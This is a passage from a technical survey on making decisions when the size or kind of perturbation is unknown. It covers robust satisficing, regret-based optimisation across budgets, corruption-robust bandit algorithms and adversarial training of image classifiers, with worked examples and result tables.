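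For example, suppose the target is 5 and the perturbation is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 3. Robust optimisation with the correct radius of 3 chooses C, which never reaches 5. RS-2 chooses B, which reaches 5 a third of the time. But if an adversary always uses a budget of 3, B loses this advantage, because both designs miss the target and B returns only 1, compared with 2.5 for C.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso propose robust satisficing as a general rule of rational choice. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that a wish for robustness commits anyone to satisficing, and the equivalence with robust optimisation supports their doubt. A person who wants the highest possible guarantee against perturbations up to 1 chooses B, as does a person who will settle for 5, so the choice does not show which standard they used. A reason to satisfice has to come from what the person needs, and a firm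 that wants as much profit as possible may have no such reason.

### Ways to set the target

A user without a natural target usually starts from the best result achievable on past data and sets the target a certain percentage worse. For costs, Long and colleagues suggest $\tau=(1+\epsilon)$ times the lowest average cost on past data, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase. Li and colleagues prove that, with a fixed $\epsilon$, the expected excess cost is at most $\epsilon$ times the true lowest cost plus a term that shrinks as records accumulate. To make the whole bound shrink, they reduce the tolerance as $N^{-\min(1/m,\,1/2)}$ for $N$ records of $m$ uncertain quantities. With two quantities, the tolerance is 10% for 100 records and 1% for 10,000. With ten, it is 63% and 40%. Like a radius calculated from past data, the tolerance shrinks as records accumulate, even if an adversary is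 about to change behaviour.

The user can also calculate the largest critical radius for many targets and choose a point on the resulting curve. On the three hills, lowering the target by 1 extends the protected radius by 0.1 while A is the best design, by 0.5 while B is, and by 2 while C is. Ben-Haim regards how much robustness is enough as a value judgement, which such a curve can inform but not settle. The user then still has to think about the likely perturbations, but only to compare a few options.

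*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* introduces conformal robust satisficing, which uses past prediction errors to interpret a target. The method minimises how much the result can miss the target per unit of prediction error. It then calculates the radius that matches the target and the share of past errors within that radius.

One of the paper's small examples can represent a firm that makes $x$ units at a cost of $x^2/2$ and sells them at a price that a model predicts to be 1. If the prediction is right, the firm earns most by making one unit, for a profit of 0.5. A lower output reduces the damage from an error in the price, so the satisficing firm makes the smallest amount that still reaches its profit target $\tau$ at the predicted price. That amount is also its fragility:

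$$\kappa(\tau)=1-\sqrt{1-2\tau}.$$

In general, the matching radius is 1 divided by the rate at which the lowest fragility rises with the target. Here that is $\sqrt{1-2\tau}$.

| Profit target | Share of the maximum given up | Output | Matching radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.48 | 4% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.375 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The radius is the square root of the share of profit given up, so a small concession gives a lot of protection. Doubling the concession raises the radius by only 41%. When profit is this flat near its maximum, a user can choose the concession roughly, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues found. But near the maximum, a small change in the target has a large effect, since giving up 1% lowers the output by a tenth.

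If 80% of past prices were within 0.5 of their predictions, a target of 0.375 corresponds to a coverage of about 80%. With 1,000 independent past errors, the estimated coverage is within 4.3 percentage points of the true coverage for all targets at once, with a probability of at least 95%. If the conformal radius for 90% coverage is 0.6, the method also guarantees a profit of at least $0.375-0.5\times0.6=0.075$ with a probability of at least 90%.

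Converting between targets and radii requires convexity conditions like those of Kurtz and van Parys, and it can fail if several constraints are uncertain. The probabilities also assume that future errors resemble past ones, and an adversary can make that assumption false. The limit on the rate of loss doesn't depend on it. If the price falls 0.7 below the prediction, the profit is still at least 0.025, however unlikely such an error seemed.

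In a simulated test of 1,000 cases, the user chose items of uncertain value, with targets set between 50% and 95% of the best value possible with perfect information. An older form of robust satisficing, which used 40 past records but not the current prediction, had no solution more often as the target rose. The conformal version had a solution in most cases and got noticeably worse only at the highest targets. A real user would not know that best value, so setting an attainable target would be harder than in this test.

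When $f$ is unknown, the learner can adjust the target during the search. The suggestion by Saday and colleagues, to keep it just below the highest lower confidence bound, amounts to using

$$\tau_t=\min\bigl(\tau,\ \max_{x\in X}\mathrm{lcb}_{t-1}(x)-c\bigr)$$

in round $t$, with a small margin $c>0$. Suppose the user wants 8 but has so far sampled only near C, whose summit is worth at least 3.6. The target then starts just below 3.6. It rises to just below 6.6 when the learner has measured B's summit as closely, and returns to 8 once it has measured A's.

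Even if a target is attainable, a very small perturbation may cause a miss. If A did not exist, the rule would settle on a target just below 7, where B's critical radius is close to 0 and a perturbation of almost any size causes a miss. The learner could lower the target until some decision is sure to reach it under perturbations up to a chosen size, but choosing that size means choosing a budget.

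## Can one decision do well at every budget at once?

A target, like an assumed radius, suits some budgets better than others. Kurtz and van Parys propose Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO), which needs neither. It looks for a decision whose worst-case value is close to the best attainable one at every budget in a range.

### The largest regret over a range of budgets

Robust optimisation brings the adversarial regret $r_\varepsilon(x)$, a decision's gap to the best attainable worst-case value, down to 0 at the assumed radius and ignores it at other budgets. GARO limits it at all budgets together:

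$$\min_{x\in X,\ \alpha\ge0}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_\varepsilon(x)\le\alpha\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\ \text{ for every }\varepsilon\in[0,E].$$

Here $E$ is the largest budget the user considers possible, and the rate function $\varphi$ sets how much regret the user will tolerate at each budget. Kurtz and van Parys formulate the problem for costs that depend on an uncertain quantity, but the formulation also applies directly to perturbed decisions.

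The simplest choice is a constant rate, $\varphi(\varepsilon)=1$, which minimises the largest regret. For the three hills with budgets from 0 to 4, the regrets are:

| Design | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3.5 | Budget 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

GARO therefore picks B, with $\alpha=3$, and the user has supplied neither a radius nor a target.

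The user supplies the range, but a rough one is often enough. A has the smallest maximum regret only if $E$ is below 0.75, and B has it for every larger $E$. The lower end of the range also matters. If the user knows the budget is at least 1, the maximum regrets of A, B and C become 5, 2.25 and 1.5, so GARO picks C.

To solve such a problem, a computer first solves an ordinary robust problem at each radius on a grid and records the best worst-case value. It then solves one more problem with a constraint for each radius. Kurtz and van Parys prove that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, provided the worst-case values do not change too abruptly. If each decision's worst-case cost rises linearly with the radius and the rate is constant, only the two ends of the range matter.

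Adversarial regret differs from the classical regret that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Savage compared a decision with the best one for the exact circumstances that occurred, so his measure also penalises a decision for missing gains in favourable circumstances. In the hub problem that Kurtz and van Parys use, minimising the largest classical regret gives a hub location with a higher worst-case cost at every radius than the location chosen by trusting the prediction.

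In the same problem, the worst-case cost of GARO's hub is never more than about 0.046 above the best attainable. Unlike the satisficing hub, GARO's hub does not match the robust hub for any radius. GARO minimises the largest regret, but its regret is not always the lowest, because the hub chosen by trusting the prediction has no regret when the prediction is correct. Kurtz and van Parys's statement that GARO's hub has lower regret than the other hubs across the entire range therefore cannot be literally true.

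### What the rate function promises

With a constant rate, the decision comes within $\alpha$ of the best attainable worst-case value at every budget. The main alternative for costs is a relative rate, which sets $\varphi$ equal to the best attainable worst-case cost. The decision then costs at most $1+\alpha$ times that amount, so with $\alpha=0.2$ it is never more than 20% above the best attainable worst-case cost.

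The two versions can select different decisions. As a share of the best attainable value, the largest losses on the three hills are 100% for A, 100% for B and 60% for C, so a relative rule picks C. B's 100% loss occurs at a budget of 3.5, where it loses all of the attainable 2.25, although it loses a larger amount, 3, at a budget of 0. If the range of budgets ended below 3, the relative rule would pick B.

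$\alpha$ may be large, in which case no decision stays close to the best at every budget and the guarantee may be worthless at some budgets. On the three hills, for example, the best attainable value at budgets of 2 or more is at most 3. Since the function is never negative, every decision comes within 3 of that value, so a guarantee of doing so adds nothing.

Kurtz and van Parys give a case in which both standard rates fail. All customers are predicted to be at 0, but they could be anywhere on a line that starts at 0 and never ends. At radius $r$, a hub at position $\mu$ has regret $(\mu-r)^2$, which grows without limit as $r$ increases, so no constant $\alpha$ works. Every hub satisfies a relative rate, because the best attainable worst-case cost is infinite at every positive radius.

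They fix this with the rate $(1+r)^q$, which allows more regret as the prediction gets worse. At $q=2$, every hub between 0 and 1 is equally good, with $\alpha=1$. The best hub is at 1/3 for $q=3$ and at about 0.21 for $q=4$. The user no longer chooses a radius, but choosing $q$ moves the hub in much the same way, because a higher $q$ gives less weight to large errors.

### Lepskii's method and the factor of two

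For one kind of problem, $\alpha$ is never above 1. Kurtz and van Parys show that GARO with a relative rate generalises Oleg Lepskii's 1993 method for estimating a quantity from data of unknown quality.

Suppose an unknown fraction of the data is corrupt. An analyst can compute one estimate for each assumed level of corruption, with a margin of error that grows with the level. Each margin is valid if the true level is no higher than the assumed one.

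| Assumed corruption | Estimate | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 | 9 to 11 |
| Medium | 12.5 | 2 | 10.5 to 14.5 |
| High | 13 | 4 | 9 to 17 |

The analyst starts with the interval for high corruption, then adds those for medium and low corruption in turn, as long as all the intervals included share a point. Here all three overlap between 10.5 and 11, so the analyst picks a point in that range. If the interval for low corruption had been 7 to 9, it would not have overlapped the medium one, and the analyst would have used only the high and medium intervals.

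Now suppose the true level is medium. The medium interval then contains both the truth and the chosen point. Each is within 2 of the estimate 12.5, so they are at most 4 apart, twice the margin of someone who knew the level. The same argument works for any true level, so not knowing the level at most doubles the guaranteed error. The margins must all hold at once, which makes each slightly wider.

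GARO can improve on the factor of two in a particular case. For each estimate, it divides the largest possible error at each budget by the smallest error that any estimate could guarantee at that budget. It then selects the estimate whose highest ratio is lowest. In the example, this gives an estimate of about 10.94, with a highest ratio of 1.78.

The proof that $\alpha\le1$ works only if the cost is a distance, because it adds the distance from the chosen point to the estimate and the distance from the estimate to the truth. For other costs the factor can be any size, and the user can find it only by solving the problem.

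### Tests on the purchasing problem

Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO in purchasing simulations, where a buyer chooses amounts of 50 items at uncertain prices. They combined five versions of the problem with five data sets for each of three kinds of price data. They ran GARO with the rate $(1+r)^q$ for five values of $q$ from 0 to 2, on a grid of 100 radii. They ran robust optimisation with five radii, from 0 to 8% of the radius that covers 99% of the training records, and satisficing with five targets.

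With normally distributed prices, GARO with $q\ge0.5$ gave better combinations of average and worst cost than the other methods. When items with high average prices had stable prices and cheap items had volatile ones, GARO with $q\ge1$ had a lower average cost on new data than a purchase based on average prices alone. Its worst cost was also close to the lowest worst cost.

The third kind of data had mostly low prices and a few extremely high ones. GARO with $q\ge0.5$ did well on average and at the 90th percentile, where robust optimisation and satisficing did worse than ignoring uncertainty. However, when $q\ge1$, its worst costs were higher than those of most other methods. A user worried about the worst case would have needed $q=0$, which gave a worst cost close to the lowest achieved. GARO took about 6 seconds on average with normally distributed prices, compared with about a second or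 less for the other methods.

These results are weaker evidence of GARO's advantage over robust optimisation than they seem, because every GARO purchase in this problem is also a robust purchase at some radius. A purchase's worst-case cost at radius $r$ is its cost at average prices plus $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of its cost. By standard convex duality, the GARO solution minimises a weighted average of these worst-case costs at several radii, which has the same form with a single intermediate value in place of $\sqrt r$. GARO must therefore do better because it implicitly selects a radius for each data set, while robust optimisation was limited to five fixed choices. Selecting a good radius automatically is still useful, but a finer search over radii could have found the same purchases.

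Kurtz and van Parys also found that, for nearly every $q$, GARO's guarantee was tighter than those of robust optimisation and satisficing at nearly all the distances where test prices occurred. They count the robust guarantee as infinite beyond the assumed radius, but the formula above gives the worst-case cost of any purchase at any radius, so a buyer who used robust optimisation could calculate the guarantee there too.

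### One schedule for every Γ

GARO finds the best compromise for a given problem, but we don't know in advance how good it will be. Alghouass, Balkanski and colleagues (2026), in *A Consistency–Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization*, prove a limit that holds for a class of problems. A planner assigns $n$ jobs to $m$ identical machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each job has a shortest and a longest possible duration, and at most $\Gamma$ jobs can take longer than their shortest duration. The planner also has a prediction of every job's duration.

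They judge a schedule in two ways. It is $a$-consistent if, when the prediction is correct, it finishes in at most $a$ times the shortest possible time. It is $b$-robust if its worst-case finishing time is at most $b$ times the best worst-case time that any schedule attains. The planner chooses a number $\lambda>0$ that sets the balance between the two, and the algorithm then produces one schedule, without knowing $\Gamma$, that is

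$$\Bigl(1+\frac2\lambda\Bigr)\text{-consistent}\quad\text{and}\quad(10\lambda+20)\text{-robust for every }\Gamma\text{ from 1 to }n.$$

A small example shows why one schedule cannot be best for every $\Gamma$. A planner has two machines and four jobs. Each job takes at least 1 hour, and the longest possible delays are 8, 6, 2 and 1 hours. The table gives the worst-case finishing times of two schedules, with each job named by its longest delay.

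| First machine | Second machine | Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6, 2, 1 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 8, 1 | 6, 2 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The best attainable times are 9, 11 and 11. At worst, the first schedule's time is 12/11 of the best, or 9% over it, and the second's is 10/9 of the best, or 11% over it.

The construction combines the problems for all budgets into one robust problem. For each $\Gamma$, the algorithm finds the best worst-case finishing time and divides every duration in the uncertainty set for that $\Gamma$ by this time. It then merges the $n$ rescaled sets. A schedule's worst-case finishing time over the merged set equals the largest ratio, across all budgets, of its worst-case finishing time to the best possible one. GARO with a relative rate minimises this largest ratio.

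Alghouass and colleagues prove that some schedule keeps this ratio at 5 or less. They sort the jobs by possible delay and divide them into layers of $m$ jobs. Each machine gets one job from each layer, so no machine collects many of the jobs with long delays. Within a layer, the longest jobs go to the machines with the least work so far. For every $\Gamma$, the shortest durations then contribute at most twice the best worst-case time, and the delays contribute at most three times that time.

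The last step uses the prediction. The algorithm leaves jobs predicted to be long where the best schedule for the prediction puts them. It takes the other jobs from a schedule that is robust over the merged set, cuts each machine's list into small blocks, and packs the blocks into the remaining time. Each block comes from a single machine of the robust schedule, so it cannot take longer than that machine could. Counting the long jobs and blocks on each machine gives a factor of $2\lambda+4$, and multiplying by 5 gives $10\lambda+20$.

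A planner who wants a 2-consistent schedule gets one that is 3-robust if $\Gamma$ is known and 40-robust if it is not. Both figures are upper bounds from proofs, so the true loss from not knowing $\Gamma$ may be much smaller. If the planner has no prediction, the layered schedule limits that loss to a factor of 5.

A single decision cannot always do well at every budget. Suppose one option costs 1 if the prediction is right and 10,000 if it is wrong, while another costs 100 either way. The first option costs 100 times as much as the second when the prediction is wrong, and the second costs 100 times as much as the first when it is right. Larger numbers can make both ratios arbitrarily large. Alghouass and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises in scheduling when machines run at different speeds, even if the planner knows that only one job can be delayed. The best schedule for the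 prediction uses the slow machines, where a single long delay does far more damage than on a fast one.

### Falsified rewards with an unknown total

The same difficulty arises in learning when an adversary falsifies the learner's observations and the total amount of falsification, $C$, is unknown. The goal is a single algorithm that loses little when $C$ is 0 and not much more than necessary when $C$ is large.

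He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, study a learner that picks one option per round for $T$ rounds. Each option has $d$ known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The adversary sees the choice and then changes the reward the learner observes. The sizes of these changes add up to $C$.

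Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as GP-UCB does, but gives some observations less weight when it estimates the unknown weights:

$$w_t=\min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{b}{\sigma_t(x_t)}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\sigma_t(x_t)$ measures how uncertain the model is about the chosen option. A falsified reward does most damage where the model knows least, and this weighting limits the effect of all the falsifications together to $bC$. If the learner knows $C$, it can set $b$ in proportion to $\sqrt d/C$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the cumulative regret is then at most

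$$d\sqrt T+dC.$$

Earlier algorithms for this setting had a bound of $d\sqrt T+dC\sqrt T$. With 5 features, a million rounds and $C=10{,}000$, the new bound is 55,000, while the old one is about 50 million, far more than a learner could lose if it loses at most 1 per round. Known lower bounds match the new bound up to logarithmic factors.

If $C$ is unknown, the learner has to assume a total $\bar C$. The regret is at most $d\sqrt T+d\bar C$ if $C\le\bar C$, but may grow in proportion to $T$ if $C$ is larger. He et al. suggest $\bar C=\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 in the example and gives a bound of 10,000 for any $C$ up to that amount. This is at most twice the bound for a learner that knows $C$. If $C$ exceeds 1,000, the learner has no useful guarantee, although one that knew $C$ would still have a bound of 55,000 at $C=10{,}000$.

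A more cautious choice is $\bar C=T^{3/4}$, or about 31,600. This protects the learner up to that total, but its bound would be about 163,000 even if nobody falsified anything.

He et al. prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. If an algorithm's average regret without falsification is never more than $R_T$, then on some problem, total falsification $C$ of order $R_T/d$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$. An algorithm with nearly the best possible regret on unfalsified data, about $d\sqrt T$, therefore has regret proportional to $T$ on some problem with $C$ of order $\sqrt T$.

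An example with two options shows why. The first option gives an average reward of 0.5. The second gives 0.25 on average in one world and 0.75 in another. Suppose the learner's regret in the first world is at most 1,000. Each try of the second option adds 0.25 to that regret, so the learner tries it at most 4,000 times on average. In the second world, the adversary subtracts 0.5 from the reward each time the learner tries the second option. This uses about 2,000 of the adversary's budget, and the learner sees exactly the rewards it would see in the first world. It therefore keeps choosing the first option and loses 0.25 in nearly every one of the million rounds. The adversary needs only a small budget because an efficient learner rarely tries options that look bad.

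### An adversary that has to commit first

That attack works only because the adversary waits to see the learner's choice. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) assumes instead that the adversary fixes its changes for all $K$ options before the learner draws one at random. It defines $C$ as the sum of the largest change in each round, whether or not the learner sees that change. To hide the better option in the example, this adversary would have to change that option's reward in every round, for a total of 500,000 instead of 2,000.

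Their algorithm, BARBAR, needs no estimate of $C$. It divides the rounds into epochs, each up to four times as long as the one before. After each epoch, it estimates the gap between each option and the best one. In the next epoch, it tries each option a number of times inversely proportional to the square of its estimated gap, so an option with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 25 times as many tries as one with a gap of 0.5.

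Unlike algorithms that discard options as they learn, BARBAR never drops an option for good and estimates each gap only from the latest epoch. An option that looked bad because of falsified rewards can therefore recover, and early false rewards don't distort the estimates indefinitely. Later epochs are longer, so the adversary has to change the rewards by a larger total to shift their averages by the same amount.

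With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

$$KC+\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac1{\Delta_i},$$

where $i^*$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is the true gap of option $i$. The second term is the usual regret on honest data. An earlier algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues also worked without knowing $C$, but its bound multiplied the two terms. With 10 options and a million rounds, the hardest honest problems cost a learner about 3,200, and BARBAR's bound stays of that order for $C$ up to about 320.

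The constants in the proof make BARBAR slow to start. With those settings and a 5% chance of failure, the first epoch lasts about 106,000 rounds, in which the algorithm tries all ten options equally often. Gupta and colleagues also give an example in which BARBAR's regret is of order $KC$, so a better analysis could not remove the factor $K$ from its bound.

He and colleagues point out that the same is possible with features. If the adversary must commit first, combining CW-OFUL with COBE, a procedure Wei and colleagues developed in 2022, gives the known-$C$ bound even when $C$ is unknown. Whether not knowing $C$ worsens the bound therefore depends on which side moves first.

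### Results from 2024 to 2026

More recent work has mostly improved the bounds for a known total. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, call an adversary strong if it acts after seeing the learner's choice and weak if it commits first. When the options and their average rewards stay fixed, they prove that the regret due to falsification is about $dC$ against a strong adversary and $\sqrt d\,C$ against a weak one. With $d = 25$ features, these are $25C$ and $5C$. To get the smaller bound, the learner must randomise its choices, because a weak adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices and do as much damage as a strong one. Their main algorithms take $C$, or an upper limit on it, as an input.

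Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study a harder case in which an adversary also chooses new true rewards in each round. Standard algorithms for such rewards divide each observation by the probability of the choice that produced it. A strong adversary can wait until the learner makes a choice that had a probability of 0.01, when one unit of falsification can add 100 units of error to the estimate. Di and Gu use estimates less sensitive to rare choices. This lowers the bound from the $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$ of Liu and colleagues to $d\sqrt T+dC$, although for general sets of options the method takes too much computation to be practical.

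| Work | When the adversary acts | Is C known? | Regret, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | After the choice | Yes | $d\sqrt T+dC$ |
| He and colleagues | After the choice | No | $d\sqrt T$ if $C\le\sqrt T$, otherwise up to $T$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | Before the choice | No | $KC+\sum_{i\neq i^*} 1/\Delta_i$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Before the choice | Yes | $d\sqrt T+\sqrt d\,C$ |
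| Di and Gu | After the choice, with changing rewards | Yes | $d\sqrt T+dC$ |

Di and Gu assume that the learner knows $C$. Their problem allows rewards to change but includes the case where they never do, so the lower bound of He and colleagues applies to it too. A future algorithm could drop the assumption for values of $C$ up to about $\sqrt T$, but handling larger values without it would mean higher regret on uncorrupted data.

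## What if the kind of perturbation is unknown, and not only its size?

Robust satisficing and GARO do not require an assumed radius, but both still measure perturbations by a distance that the user chooses. This distance determines which perturbations count as equally large, so it reflects the kind of perturbation the user expects. Choosing the wrong distance can change the decision, just as choosing the wrong radius can.

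### How a change of units changes the decision

Suppose a manufacturer hardens parts in an oven and can set the temperature and the time. Recipe P reaches the target if the temperature is within 10 °C of its setting and the time is within 2 minutes of its setting. Recipe Q tolerates errors of up to 4 °C and 5 minutes. With Euclidean distance, a recipe's critical radius is the smaller of its two tolerances, and which one is smaller depends on the units used for temperature and time.

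| Unit of time | Critical radius of P | Critical radius of Q | RS-2 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.03 | 0.08 | Q |
| Minutes | 2 | 4 | Q |
| Seconds | 10 | 4 | P |

RS-2 picks Q if the manufacturer records time in minutes and P if it records time in seconds, although the oven is the same. More generally, if an error of one minute counts as much as an error of $s$ degrees, RS-2 picks Q when $s<2$ and P when $s>2$.

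The better recipe depends on which errors occur. If the temperature can be off by 3 °C and the time by 3 minutes, Q reaches the target but P may not. If the temperature can be off by 8 °C and the time by only 1 minute, P reaches the target but Q may not.

Multiplying every distance by the same number rescales both critical radii by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. RS-2 therefore requires only the relative sizes of the errors, while robust optimisation also requires their overall size. Even the relative sizes can be hard to supply. With six settings, the user must provide five ratios, or 20 numbers if the distance also has to describe which errors tend to occur together. One sensible approach is to divide each error by its typical size, so that a typical temperature error and a typical timing error both count as 1, but the user then has to know those typical sizes.

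### Limiting how often the adversary acts

Another way to assume less about the perturbation is to limit how often it occurs instead of its size. Ezzerg and colleagues did this for falsified results in November 2025, with an adversary that can falsify at most $T_c$ results.

Their method changes how the Gaussian process treats a suspicious result. An ordinary GP assumes the same noise variance $\lambda$ for every observation. Theirs multiplies $\lambda$ by

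$$J_t=1+\left(\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ |y_t-g(x_t)|-L\bigr)}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $g(x_t)$ is a reference value for the result, $L$ is the largest deviation from it that seems plausible, and $c$ sets how quickly trust falls beyond that. Within the plausible range, $J_t=1$ and the model is an ordinary GP. Far outside it, the model treats the result as almost pure noise.

In the earlier example of a single sample with $\lambda=0.01$ and $k(x,x)=1$, a genuine result of 1 still gives a robust estimate of 0.99 if $g=0$, $L=2$ and $c=1$. A false result of 1,000 moves the ordinary estimate to 990 but the robust one only to 0.1. The most damaging false result is a moderate one of about 10, which moves the robust estimate to about 6. An infinitely large false result does no damage, but each moderate one does some, so the number of them has to be limited.

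Ezzerg and colleagues give two algorithms that, like GP-UCB, choose decisions by an upper confidence bound. Both widen the bounds to allow for $T_c$ falsified results. The first algorithm keeps the reference value at 0 and sets $L$ high enough for every honest result to fall in the plausible range. The second runs the same kind of model and uses its estimate as the reference value for another model, which adapts better to the data. That other model doesn't use its own estimate as the reference value, because an adversary could gradually shift the estimate until honest results looked suspicious.

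The tolerated numbers of falsifications follow from the regret bounds. For the algorithm with a fixed reference value, the bound is, up to logarithms,

$$\Psi(T_c)\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{T_c}\bigr)\sqrt{\beta'_T\,T(\gamma_T+T_c)},$$

where $\beta'_T$ comes from the usual confidence bounds and $\Psi(T_c)$ grows in proportion to $T_c$. If $T_c=T^a$ and $f$ is very smooth, so that $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, the bound grows as $T^{1/2+2a}$. It grows more slowly than $T$ only if $a<1/4$. For the adaptive algorithm, the exponent is $1/2+7a/2$, which requires $a<1/7$. In a million rounds, $T^{1/4}$ is about 32 and $T^{1/7}$ about 7.

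Much of this strictness comes from the factor $\Psi$. The learner doesn't know which results are genuine, so it cannot compute how uncertain it would be if it used only those, and $\Psi$ allows for this. Without it, the limits would be $a<1/2$ and $a<1/3$. In experiments with about $T^{1/3}$ falsifications, both algorithms did better than GP-UCB. This included tuning a 36-parameter controller for a simulated lunar lander, although no method had settled after 300 rounds. A simpler method that discards suspected outliers also did well on problems with one or two variables, but did worse than GP-UCB on the lander. With no falsifications, the new algorithms have the same order of regret as GP-UCB.

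The theorem of Ezzerg and colleagues therefore assumes a known limit on the number of falsifications instead of on their total size. Neither assumption is weaker than the other. An adversary who changes each of 10,000 results by 0.01 uses a total of only 100, which suits the algorithms for bandits with a total corruption budget, but every result is falsified, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also needs a limit on the norm of $f$. In their experiments, Ezzerg and colleagues estimated $T_c$ by counting the results outside the plausible range. This worked well, but the proof doesn't cover it.

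### Adversarial training and its fixed budget

Image classifiers show most clearly how much depends on the kind of perturbation. A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network label it wrongly. The standard defence is adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Bigr].$$

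Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $L_\theta$ is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier labels the image wrongly. This is the max-min objective with the signs reversed, because we want the loss to be small. The decision is now the set of weights, and the adversary perturbs the images. For each training image, the computer repeatedly changes the colour values in the direction that raises the loss, moving the image back into the permitted set whenever it leaves. The computer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

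The norm $\|\delta\|$ is usually $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single colour value, or $L_2$, the Euclidean length of all the changes together. The two permit quite different attacks. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by that much, for a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An $L_2$ budget of 1 rules out a change of that length, but allows one value to change from 0 to 1, which is 32 times the $L_\infty$ limit.

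Training against a fixed norm and budget is still common. For example, all four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of at most 4/255.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured accuracy when only the assumed size of the perturbation is wrong. They trained a separate network for each budget and attacked each network at every budget. The table gives some of the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent.

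| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| TCN, told the budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 45.2 |

Training for 8/255 lowers accuracy by 11 points when there is no attack, while training for 1/255 lowers it by almost 23 points when the attack is at 8/255. On this data, overestimating the budget is safer than underestimating it.

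The last two rows show Hou and Liu's own method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN). This single network takes the budget as an input and rescales its internal signals accordingly. During training, each image comes with a randomly drawn budget. A user who doesn't know the budget can set the input to 8/255 and still do better at every budget than with the network trained only for 8/255.

The advantage doesn't carry over to every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the larger of the two TCN networks reached 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that perturbation size. On a text classification task, ordinary adversarial training for the largest perturbations beat TCN under the strongest attacks, by 23.3% to 19.8%.

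### Maximising the margin instead

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed budget from training. They define an image's margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it, which is the classifier's critical radius for that image. Their method tries to enlarge the average margin. Unlike RS-2, which looks for the one decision with the largest radius, MMA training has to use a single set of weights for thousands of images.

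For each correctly labelled image, the method attacks at some initial size and then searches along the direction of that attack for the point where the label changes. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary between labels away from the image. The effective budget therefore differs between images and changes during training.

Ding and colleagues also explain the problem with a fixed budget. Adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is smaller than that margin. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin may shrink, and training neglects the difficult images. In one test on 500 training images, 37.8% still had margins below 0.05 after adversarial training with a fixed budget, compared with 20.4% after margin maximisation.

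The user still sets a cap on how large the method can make a margin. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with budgets and caps in units of 1/255. The average covers unperturbed images and eight attack sizes from 4 to 32.

| Training | No attack | Attack at 8 | Attack at 16 | Attack at 24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget 8 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Fixed budget 16 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
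| Fixed budget 24 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Margin, cap 12 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 26.9 |
| Margin, cap 32 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 30.5 |

The choice of cap matters much less than the choice of budget. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 4 points, while a fixed budget of 24 left the classifier no better than chance among ten classes. Most of that collapse was a failure of the training procedure, since the average recovered to 26.5 when Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from 0 to 24. TRADES, which uses a fixed budget and balances separate terms for accuracy and robustness, had the highest average in the table. Margin maximisation is therefore easier to set up than adversarial training with a fixed budget, but not clearly more robust. It also measures every margin in one norm.

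### Attacks of a kind not used in training

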